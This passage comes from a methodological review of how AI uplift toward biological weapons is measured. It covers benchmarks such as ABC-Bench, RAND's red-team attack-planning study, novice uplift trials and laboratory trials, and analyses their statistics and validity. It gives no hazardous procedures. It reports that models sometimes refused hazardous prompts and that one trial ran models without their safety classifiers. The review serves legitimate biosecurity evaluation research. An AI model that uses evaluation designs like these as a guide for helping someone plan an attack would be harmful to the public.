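How the researchers combined the ratings made a big difference. At the stricter of two safety standards, 47.6% of answers counted as concerning if they were either hazardous or both accurate and complete. Only 10.0% did if they had to be all three. The first rule earned the model a C and the second an A. (The breakdown by category must contain an error, because it puts every category at 75.9% or more under the first rule, which can't average to 47.6%.)

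Ackerman and colleagues report no measure of how well the specialists agreed. Before analysis, they discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from the median for that answer. If three specialists rated an answer 3, 6 and 9 out of 10, only the 6 would remain, and the data would no longer show a serious disagreement. Discarding these ratings changed the medians by less than 2%, so the averages are probably sound, but estimating reliability would require the original ratings.

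The model did about equally well in all nine categories of prompt, and Ackerman and colleagues suggest that safeguards should therefore cover all of them. That may be right, but the specialists could also have formed a general opinion of the model and applied it to every category, as the schoolchildren's classmates seem to have done in Kelley and Krey's study. More consistent grading wouldn't show whether the specialists did this, but results from a second method might.

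### ABC-Bench and its three laboratory runs

ABC-Bench, the set of computer tasks that SecureBio later gave GPT-5.5, uses a program instead of graders to check each submission against fixed criteria and give partial credit. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models ten times on each of three tasks. They also paid biologists with PhDs or equivalent experience to attempt the tasks without AI, for a total of 175 hours.

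| Task | Models' scores | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.33 (12 experts) |
| A problem about DNA-synthesis screening | 0.39 to 0.78 (four models; the rest refused all or nearly all attempts) | 0.22 (13 experts) |
| Writing a script for a laboratory robot | 0.51 to 1.00 | 0.20 (9 experts) |

The experts scored low partly because all three tasks required Python, whereas a biologist designing DNA fragments would normally use a dedicated design tool. Liu and colleagues corrected simple syntax errors in the experts' code before scoring it, but other coding errors remained. The gap between models and experts therefore reflects programming skill as well as knowledge of biology.

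The tasks don't obviously measure one ability. Across the eight models, scores for fragment design and robot scripts have a rank correlation of about −0.35. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.85 to 0.47. Three of the models also refused more than half of the fragment-design attempts.

Unlike most graded protocols, ABC-Bench had one of its tasks tested in a laboratory. Its developers asked OpenAI's o4-mini-high to write scripts for a robot that joins pieces of DNA. A human assistant gave the model the instructions for a commercial kit, photographs of the robot's deck and the locations of the materials. If a script wouldn't compile, the assistant passed the error message back and the model revised the script. Once it compiled, the robot ran it unchanged. All three runs assembled DNA with the expected sequence.

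These runs show that a model's script can work on a real robot when a person sets up the equipment and relays error messages. Code that passes the benchmark's checking program therefore works in practice at least sometimes.

They are much weaker evidence about the score. With three successes in three attempts, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 29% to 100%. The runs also used a different model of robot from the benchmark, and a kit that came with control DNA from the manufacturer. Liu and colleagues noticed that scripts succeeded more often in the laboratory than in simulation, probably because the AI model didn't always check its own work on the benchmark, while in the laboratory someone kept returning the errors to it.

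The more basic problem is that every run fell in the same cell of this table:

| | Correct assembly | Failed assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts from a high-scoring model | 3 | 0 |
| Scripts from a low-scoring model | Not tried | Not tried |

SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* says that the developers ran the experiment in June 2025 and chose o4-mini-high partly because it did well on the benchmark. Nobody ran scripts from a model that did badly. The score would be a useful guide to laboratory results if those scripts had failed, but would have no predictive value if they had worked just as well, perhaps because the kit tolerates small errors. The three successes are equally likely in both cases. A correlation between score and outcome can't be calculated because the outcome never varied.

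### A study that could estimate the correlation

The missing study would be fairly simple. Researchers would choose a harmless assembly task and collect scripts for it from human experts and many models, old and new. They would score every script and pick some from each part of the range, including the bottom. A robot would then run the selected scripts in random order, and the people preparing the materials and sequencing the DNA would not know the scores.

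The researchers would have to decide in advance what to do about scripts that don't compile. Returning error messages to some models and not others would make the results meaningless, so every script should get the same number of revisions, possibly none. Scripts that still fail to compile should count as failures, and a second analysis should leave them out. Without the second analysis, a strong correlation might show only that the score detects broken code.

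If 80% of high-scoring scripts work and 40% of low-scoring ones do, the researchers would need about 23 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That difference corresponds to a correlation of 0.41, with a 95% interval from about 0.14 to 0.63 for 46 scripts. Scripts from the same model tend to share errors, so the researchers should use many models rather than many scripts from a few. Running some scripts twice would show how much of the variation in outcomes is due to chance.

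Experts could also grade the same protocols by hand. Researchers could then compare both kinds of grading against the same laboratory outcome and check whether either predicts success better than the model's general capability does.

Robots have an advantage over people in testing protocols because they follow instructions literally. An experienced technician will probably fill in a missing step without thinking, and the experiment will succeed despite the flaw, whereas a beginner might not notice the omission. Marks for the same protocols could therefore correlate weakly with outcomes when technicians run them and strongly when beginners do.

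### RAND's 2024 red-team study

A RAND experiment that graded attack plans was an early influence on the debate about AI and bioweapons. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model available in summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

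Four biology experts marked each plan's biological feasibility from 1 to 9, and four security experts marked its operational feasibility. RAND combined the two marks with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan with marks of 9 and 1 gets 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5, so a high operational mark does less to offset a very low biological one.

Plans written with AI averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans written without it. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and none of the plans was satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not usefully assist with planning such an attack.

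The experiment was too small to support much confidence in a null result. The 95% interval for the effect of AI, calculated from the published scores, runs from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so a modest benefit remained possible. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it searched the internet instead, so the result also reflects the model's refusals as well as its knowledge.

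The grading procedure affected marks more than access to AI did. The experts gave initial marks, met to discuss each plan and then marked it again. The discussion lowered marks by more than half a point on average, over twice the difference between plans written with and without access to AI.

A team very experienced with language models joined late and scored 5.24, the highest mark. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this was almost double the average of the corresponding teams. But only four experts marked its plan, and they did so without the discussion that lowered the other teams' marks. Mouton and colleagues attributed the team's success to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model.

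Walsh also described a trade-off in this kind of study. One or two people can mark 100 responses to a single scenario. RAND's freer format gives results that generalize better, but it took eight experts to mark 15 plans.

RAND's finding is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns models more than three years old. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, discusses it alongside an OpenAI study with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant improvement over using the internet alone. The review describes the later evidence from laboratory tasks as mixed. The evidence on written work has changed more, since Anthropic found gains on its acquisition task large enough to help justify stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

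### Uplift trials that end in a written plan

An uplift trial has to specify whom it compares and how it measures what they achieved. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so it can show that AI access caused people's plans to get higher marks, but not that plans with higher marks are more likely to work.

In developers' acquisition trials, novices write a plan but don't carry it out, because nobody should, so the outcome is a graded protocol. If AI makes plans longer and better organized, and graders are generous to such plans, scores will rise both in these trials and in tests where the model writes the plan alone. That agreement could easily be mistaken for convergent evidence.

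In Reflection's trial of its Beam model, ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to write a plan. One specialist marked the plans, giving credit for sequences of steps as well as individual steps. With only one grader, there is no way to estimate how reliable the marks are.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't measure material uplift, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines as the increase in an attacker's capability over what other public tools would allow.

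Ackerman and colleagues use the word "uplift" even more loosely. Their benchmark has no participants. They chose prompts that are hard to answer with ordinary search tools, and they treat a high rating for the model's answer as a sign of uplift. This is protocol grading with a carefully chosen set of questions, and it does not show whether a novice could have obtained the answer or used it.

The small pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* tested participants on actual laboratory work, so no grader had to guess whether a plan would have worked. Participants worked for three days, with a criterion for success on each day, using either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT. Anyone who failed could try the whole sequence again. Only one more person finished in the ChatGPT group than in the internet-only group.

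## Eight biology benchmarks taken by novices with and without AI

Uplift trials depend much less on a grader's opinion when they use questions with an answer key than when they end in a written plan. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, gave novices many of the same benchmarks that AI models take alone, so it has scores from two of the four methods, knowledge tests and uplift trials, on the same subjects.

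Ten participants from mostly non-STEM backgrounds, such as English and psychology, spent two months on the six benchmarks that consist of separate questions. They alternated between conditions, using AI on one task and only the internet on the next, which controls for differences in ability between people. Another 47 participants, who had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python, did the other two benchmarks, which have longer tasks: ABC-Bench and a virus-design exercise called Long-Form Virology. Each of these participants worked in only one condition. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for a multiple-response question to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology.

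Participants with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available partway through the study. All four were released in the first half of 2025, so the scores understate what novices could do with current models.

The researchers used participants' own accounts of their backgrounds to decide who was a novice. One participant who was working without AI mentioned past laboratory work in their notes. If many others had such experience, the scores without AI would be too high and the uplift too low.

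### What the odds ratio means

Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly that novices without it had (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper's abstract describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of accuracies. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of 18%.

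This fits the adjusted accuracies Zhang and colleagues report: AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. Starting from 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of 12% and 27%, so the benefit is large even at the lower end.

### Scores by benchmark

Novices with AI outscored novices without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. The table lists the scores that the paper gives as numbers. Most of the others appear only in a chart in the paper.

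| Benchmark | Questions | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts | Models alone, average | Models alone, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 | – |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | – | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 28 | – | 0.422 | – | – | 0.605 |
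| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many fields) | 18 | – | 0.278 | – | 0.107 | 0.211 |
| Long-Form Virology | 1, in six parts | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – | – |

The paper gives 0.492 and 0.605 as examples of the best model coming first, though it doesn't explicitly label them as best-model scores. The other two benchmarks are World Class Biology and ABC-Bench. On ABC-Bench, AI helped novices with robot scripts and with fragment design, which had the largest gain in the study. Novices scored zero on the DNA-synthesis screening task with or without AI, although some models did well on it when working alone.

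Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. This result appears in the abstract, but it is less certain than the comparison with novices without AI. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 on the three multiple-response tests. The benchmarks also had few questions. Virology had 60, and question sampling alone gives the novices' score a standard error of about 5.8 points, which is larger than their 5.5-point lead over the experts. The gaps between novices with AI and experts on human pathogens and molecular biology are also less than one and a half standard errors. By contrast, the virology gap between novices with and without AI is 22.6 points.

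Novices with AI often did worse than the models alone. On molecular biology, they scored about half as well as the best model. They may sometimes have rejected correct answers because they didn't know enough biology to tell which ones to trust. About half of the participants with AI expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models.

Refusals could also have held them back, but Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure comes from an AI model's coding of participants' notes, which may not mention every difficulty. The same coding recorded "LLM refusal" for 22.1% of participants in the condition without AI, who had no model to refuse them, so either the code means something else or the annotations are unreliable.

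### Do the benchmarks agree about where AI helps?

Participants could switch freely between models, so the matrix has to use tasks as the unit of analysis. It can then show whether models help novices most on the benchmarks where the models score highest on their own.

The stated figures are too few to test this. Human pathogens is the only benchmark in the table with scores from novices in both conditions and from models alone. Justen found that o3 did about twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only part of the virology test. If that also held for the whole test, the best model's virology score would be about 0.44. That would still give only two benchmarks, which is too few for a meaningful correlation, and one model score would be a best score while the other is an average.

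Even which of the two benchmarks had more uplift depends on how it is measured:

| Measure of uplift | Virology | Human pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 22.6 points | 30.9 points |
| Ratio of accuracies | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Odds ratio | 7.1 | 6.1 |

Uplift was larger on human pathogens than on virology when measured as a difference, but smaller when measured as either kind of ratio. The order changes because novices without AI did worse on virology, and a low starting score makes ratios large. Researchers would have to choose a measure before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives better agreement.

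Comparing assisted scores with best-model scores tests whether novices with AI score highest on the benchmarks where models do. Three benchmarks have both scores, namely molecular biology, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The correlation across them is 0.62, or 0.5 using ranks. Adding virology, with the rough estimate of 0.44, lowers the rank correlation to 0.2. With so few benchmarks, adding one can easily change the result.

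Complete results for all eight benchmarks wouldn't help much. With eight points, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.89, and a correlation would have to exceed 0.71 to differ significantly from zero. The benchmarks also aren't independent, because SecureBio developed at least five of them and the same ten people answered the questions in six.

Individual questions would be a better unit of analysis. The six benchmarks with separate questions have 206, but most of these have only two participants each, presumably one in each condition. In that case the uplift on a question can only be 1, 0 or −1, which is very noisy. If true uplift varied across the virology questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability of these scores would be only about 0.16, and even a perfect measure of where AI helps would be expected to correlate with them at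 no more than 0.40.

But a large number of questions can partly make up for noise. With 206 questions, an observed correlation of 0.25 would have an interval from about 0.12 to 0.37. Zhang and colleagues should already have most of the data for this analysis. They would need to calculate the correlation within each benchmark and then combine the results, because differences between benchmarks could otherwise create a correlation.

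### Shared questions inflate agreement

Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence of convergence, because the models and the novices answered the same questions and the researchers marked both against the same key. Having a model answer a question and having a person ask a model the same question are much more similar methods than the ones Campbell and Fiske had in mind.

In the study, 80.5% of participants with AI asked a model for a direct answer at least once. Suppose novices submit a model's answer on a fraction *c* of the questions, chosen at random, and otherwise answer as they would without AI. If models alone score *M* and novices without AI score *C*, then:

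score with AI = *cM* + (1 − *c*)*C*

uplift = *c*(*M* − *C*)

When novices know almost nothing, *C* is close to zero and the uplift is roughly *cM*, the model's own score multiplied by how often people copy it. If people copied equally often on every benchmark, model scores and uplift would correlate almost perfectly, but the correlation would show only that people can pass on the model's answers.

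On human pathogens, the measured uplift is 0.309, and *M* − *C* is 0.307 if *M* is the average model score. The novices with AI did about as well as they would have by submitting an average model's answer to every question. They probably didn't do that, since 83.1% of participants with AI reported checking some of what the models told them, but their checking didn't noticeably improve the average result. Unlike a knowledge test, the trial measures how much of a model's ability reaches the person using it. On molecular biology, much of the best model's ability evidently didn't reach the novices.

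Mistakes in the questions can also make the results of models and novices with AI correlate. Suppose one question in five has a faulty key that marks correct answers wrong, so both fail it. On the other questions, each gets 60% right, independently of each other. Their results would still correlate across questions at about 0.23, entirely because of the faulty keys. Ambiguous wording could have a similar effect.

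Researchers could reduce the problem by randomly splitting each benchmark's questions in half and giving one half to models and the other to novices. Faulty answer keys would then no longer affect both scores on the same question. Researchers would have to compare scores by benchmark or topic rather than by question, and both halves would still have the same format. Giving the novices a different kind of task that tests the same skill, such as laboratory work, would be better.

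*CentaurBench*, which covers ordinary work tasks, suggests a way to use models as the unit of analysis. Each model does a task directly and also writes advice for a weaker model that then does the task. Replacing novices with a standard weak model would make it practical to measure uplift for dozens of models. But the direct and advice scores come from the same tasks, and a weak model may not misunderstand advice in the way a beginner does.

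### Long-Form Virology: uplift disappeared

On Long-Form Virology, novices scored 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues think AI had less to contribute because they gave both groups the published paper that the task is based on, so participants only had to interpret the paper, not find it. Scale AI, the company that ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, gives the same explanation in its summary.

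The explanation is plausible because models working on the task alone consistently found the relevant literature without being given the paper, so they could probably have saved a novice much of the search. If so, the uplift disappeared because the baseline improved, not because the models were worse at virology. A knowledge test has no such baseline, so a model's score on it would stay the same however good a novice's other resources were.

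However, the study didn't test this explanation. A test would need four groups, one for each combination of having or not having the paper and having or not having AI. If the explanation is right, AI should help much more in the groups without the paper. The results for separate parts of the task are also more mixed than the explanation suggests. The group with AI did significantly better on the fourth part, while the group without it did better on the second, third and fifth.

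AI may still have provided uplift on this task. Only 15 people did it, so there were probably seven or eight in each condition. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the effect of AI would run from about −27 to +18 points, which includes a substantial benefit.

Scale AI also says the largest gaps between conditions appeared on longer, more complex tasks. Fragment design, which allowed up to five hours, fits that pattern, but Long-Form Virology, the longest task, had no gap.

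Comparing people with models is even harder on this task. Novices with AI outscored the average model, but two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero. If the two models that refused had scored zero and the other two had scored 0.80, the average would be 0.40. Novices scoring 0.534 would then beat the average but do much worse than either model that answered. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the human participants' prompt, so they marked people on seven criteria in the final part and models on ten.

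### Humanity's Last Exam: novices beat the models

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 0.278, compared with 0.211 for the best model alone and 0.107 for the average model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working with a model over several exchanges is particularly valuable on less structured, open-ended tasks. If so, the scores of models alone would underestimate what people can do with AI on such tasks, which would make the two methods disagree.

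The questions may not have been open-ended. The paper describes the benchmark as short-answer in its text but lists it as single-select in its table of formats, and one participant's notes discuss answer choices. Long-Form Virology is a much more open-ended task, and AI didn't help there.

The novices also had resources that the models may have lacked. They had up to four hours per question and could search the internet, compare several models and use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports. Models working alone answered each question from a single prompt. A few participants found the exact questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted online. The researchers asked participants not to look at the answers and stopped collecting data early for Humanity's Last Exam, but participants might still have seen an answer by accident.

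Chance could also explain the result. The study used 18 questions from this benchmark, so the novices' score of 0.278 corresponds to five correct answers. The exact 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 0.10 to 0.53, which includes both model scores. With one fewer correct answer, the novices would have scored 0.222, almost the same as the best model.

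## The Active Site laboratory trial of 153 novices

A novice who answers written questions better with AI may still be unable to make an experiment work. The largest published test of this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, most of them at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were accurate pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling DNA), virus production and measuring RNA. The trial used a virus that doesn't cause disease in place of a dangerous one. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came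 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for hazardous requests.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. Staff judged success by measurements such as the share of cells still alive, without knowing which group a sample came from.

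The trial left out some hard parts of the real process, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and carrying one product through the whole workflow. About half of the participants came from biological fields, so the group was probably less naive than the English and psychology graduates one might picture as novices.

### Planned and unplanned results

Active Site's preregistered primary outcome was completing cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four participants with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The table shows this result and those for the individual tasks. The single-task percentages, except the one for cell culture, are calculated from the published ratios and differences.

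| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
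| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

The *P* values are one-sided, so they test only whether AI helped. Two-sided values for the positive results would be roughly twice as large.

Cell culture came closest to a clear effect. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (*P* = 0.025). Active Site had planned this comparison as a supporting analysis, but it tested four secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. Four independent tests have a 19% chance of producing at least one *P* value below 0.05 by luck. A standard adjustment would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and this result does not meet it. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (*P* = 0.02), but Active Site had labelled that comparison exploratory in its plan.

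The more favorable numbers come from analyses outside the plan. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI multiplied the rate of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The raw ratio was 0.79. The model reverses the direction of the result because it also uses data from the other tasks and from partial successes within the core sequence, where the AI group mostly did better. For a new task of the same general kind, the model predicts a ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

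Hong and colleagues say the upper end of that last interval makes an average uplift above 2.6 unlikely. That seems fair for these models and participants if the tasks are representative of laboratory work, though five tasks are a small sample.

The researchers also split the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the last step of molecular cloning. These 21 leads are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, and the same people did all the tasks. In a regression that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

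The count also depends on the thresholds the researchers chose. One step in virus production requires a certain share of cells to take up the supplied DNA, and for the step analysis the researchers set this share at a fifth of the level in the registered milestone. At the registered level, the AI group was slightly behind (13.0% against 13.2%).

In the AI group, more participants passed the final test for virus production (18.2%) than passed the milestone that was supposed to come before it. The milestone measured how many cells took up the DNA, while the final test measured how much virus they made. After the study, but before they knew who was in which group, the researchers also lowered the passing threshold for the final test to a fifth of its original level. The two measurements of the same skill lead to different conclusions about whether AI made any difference.

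### Too few successes to measure

Active Site had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The actual rates were so low that the primary outcome had a floor effect, meaning that nearly everyone scored zero whether they had almost finished or barely started.

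So few participants succeeded that a handful of people could have changed the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio of its success rate to the internet group's from 0.79 to 1.18. At the internet group's success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

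A floor also limits correlations. If every participant had taken a written test with normally distributed scores, and the nine people who completed the core tasks had the nine highest scores, the test would have separated them perfectly from everyone else. Yet its correlation with completion would be only about 0.50. For cell culture, where 62% of participants succeeded, a test that separated the two groups equally well would have a correlation of 0.78. An evaluator who compared those two figures might wrongly conclude that the written test was better at predicting success in cell culture.

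### What the trial can say about convergence

Hong and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between benchmark results and practical usefulness. This gap is in the size of AI's effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that AI made novices several times more accurate in a computer-based trial, a much larger gain than any central estimate from the laboratory. But convergent validity depends on whether benchmarks rank models in the same order as laboratory results do, and the two rankings would still match if every model's help shrank by the same proportion in the laboratory.

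As in the computer-based trial, participants could switch between models, so there is only one uplift result for all the models together. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the text generated, Google's for 32.6% and Anthropic's for 25.7%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through. Comparing people who preferred Claude with people who preferred Gemini wouldn't isolate each model's effect, because participants chose for themselves and the groups may have differed in other ways.

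Active Site also picked these companies' models because they scored highest on biology benchmarks, including SecureBio's virology test and ProtocolQA. This was a sensible way to find out how much the best models helped, but it meant that no participant used a model with poor scores, so the trial can't show whether models with better scores help more.

Even a trial that tested each of these models separately would have this problem, which statisticians call restricted range. If *r* is the correlation across all models, and *u* is the standard deviation of benchmark scores among the chosen models divided by the standard deviation among all models, then:

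*r* (chosen models) = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Suppose benchmark scores and uplift correlate at 0.70 across all models, and the chosen models' scores vary only a third as much as usual. The expected correlation among the chosen models is then 0.31. This calculation assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter at every level. Testing strong, middling and weak models would avoid the problem, though it may be hard to persuade a funder to fund eight weeks of laboratory work on a weak one.

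With tasks as the unit, a benchmark can be tested by whether AI helps most on the tasks where the benchmark predicts it will. The five ratios in the table run from 0.85 to 1.58, but they vary no more than they would by chance, so there are no reliable differences between tasks for a benchmark to predict. Cochran's *Q*, a standard test of whether the ratios differ, is 2.9, and sampling error alone would give about 4. This is a rough check because the same people did every task.

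The order of the tasks also makes the results harder to interpret, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If AI helped them finish cell culture sooner, they had more time for virus production and would have done better at it even if the models could not provide any information about viruses.

Only the participants form a reasonably large sample, and their results offer some evidence about discriminant validity. A statistical model that included a general skill level for each person predicted success better than one that considered only the task and the group. On average, it assigned a probability of about 0.67 to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 0.62 for the simpler model. People who succeeded at one task therefore tended to succeed at others. This could reflect laboratory aptitude, but also persistence, since the researchers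 counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failing every task they hadn't completed.

Reasoning ability seems to have mattered about as much as AI access. Each additional standard deviation on a nonverbal reasoning test multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by 1.91 (1.24 to 2.94), while AI access multiplied them by about 1.79. How much people used the models made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73). The interval includes a substantial benefit from heavier use, and the estimate could understate any benefit because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

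### How well could a benchmark predict trials like this?

Suppose other teams repeated the trial, each with a different model, and correlated the uplift results with benchmark scores. Random error would limit that correlation even for a perfect benchmark, as with the 50-novice groups discussed earlier.

The pooled result for the core tasks gives a rough idea of the error. Ratios are easier to handle as natural logarithms, which put halving and doubling equally far from no effect. The 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35 becomes −0.37 to 0.85, a width of 1.23. A 95% interval covers 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.31.

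Next, suppose the models' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same scale. A model one standard deviation above average would then raise success rates by a factor 1.35 times as large as an average model's. The reliability of the trial results is then:

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.31²) = 0.48

The ceiling for a perfect benchmark is therefore √0.48, or 0.69. The figure of 0.3 is invented, because nobody has measured how much laboratory uplift varies between models. Other values give quite different answers:

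| Standard deviation of true effects | Reliability of the trials | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The calculation also assumes that each trial has its own control group, the same number of participants and a similar success rate, and that its errors are independent of the benchmark's. It treats a Bayesian credible interval as ordinary sampling error, which probably overstates the trial's reliability because pooling the tasks narrows the interval. Using the interval for the registered primary outcome instead doubles the standard error to 0.61, which lowers reliability to 0.19 and the ceiling to 0.44.

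Benchmark scores also contain measurement error. If a benchmark had a reliability of 0.95 and its true correlation with uplift were 0.70, the expected observed correlation would be about 0.47. Ten trials of this size would require 1,530 participants, and a correlation of 0.47 across the ten trials would have a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.85. Because that interval includes zero, researchers still couldn't tell whether the benchmark predicted uplift at all.

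### The Los Alamos pilot and the dispute over power

One possible response is to stop aiming for statistical precision. Romero-Severson and colleagues take roughly this position. In their Los Alamos National Laboratory pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025), ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein.

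The size of the effect depends on how one counts:

| Measure of success | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

With groups of five, only results at least as lopsided as 4–0 or 5–1 would be statistically significant on a two-sided test. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

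Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people make mistakes and how they use the AI. In an early version of the pilot, for example, ChatGPT's instructions to volunteers repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Researchers can learn from that error without a control group, and they could not have found it from a success rate.

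Differences between people are normally a reason to recruit more of them. With ten participants, one unusually capable person can make AI look helpful or useless, and no amount of description would reveal which it was. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest putting about 100 people in the AI group to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. A group of that size would have only a 63% chance of including even one such case. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 people, and researchers would still need a control group to know whether AI was responsible.

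They also recommend a task that almost nobody can do without AI. Their own task was too easy, since most of the control group finished it. Active Site's core sequence came much closer to meeting this standard, but the result was still inconclusive because almost nobody could do it with AI either. The recommendation is statistically sound. If nobody in Active Site's internet group had succeeded, five successes in the AI group would have been significant. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13. But a good task also has to be possible with AI, and researchers can't know that before they run the trial.

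*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view on statistical power. Its 33 guidelines recommend calculating the sample size in advance and using a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. They advise researchers to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when they have no better information. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability at that threshold would take about 330 to 590 participants in total, two to four times Active Site's 153.

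A threshold as strict as 0.005 is questionable for biosecurity, where missing a real danger may be worse than raising a false alarm. It would have cut Active Site's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from 36% to about 10%. A developer could then report "no significant uplift" from almost any trial it could afford to run. The guidelines offer a better option, equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would be too small to matter and then check whether the trial rules out anything larger. If the limit were a doubling of the completion rate, Active Site's trial would not have passed, because both the planned interval and the pooled one extend beyond 2.

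The two positions are closer than they first appear, because the guidelines also call for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews to explain why an effect occurs, and for effect sizes with confidence intervals, not just a verdict. (The framework's developers acknowledge that it is untested.) Active Site collected both kinds of evidence. People with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 40% of them never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping declined over the eight weeks.

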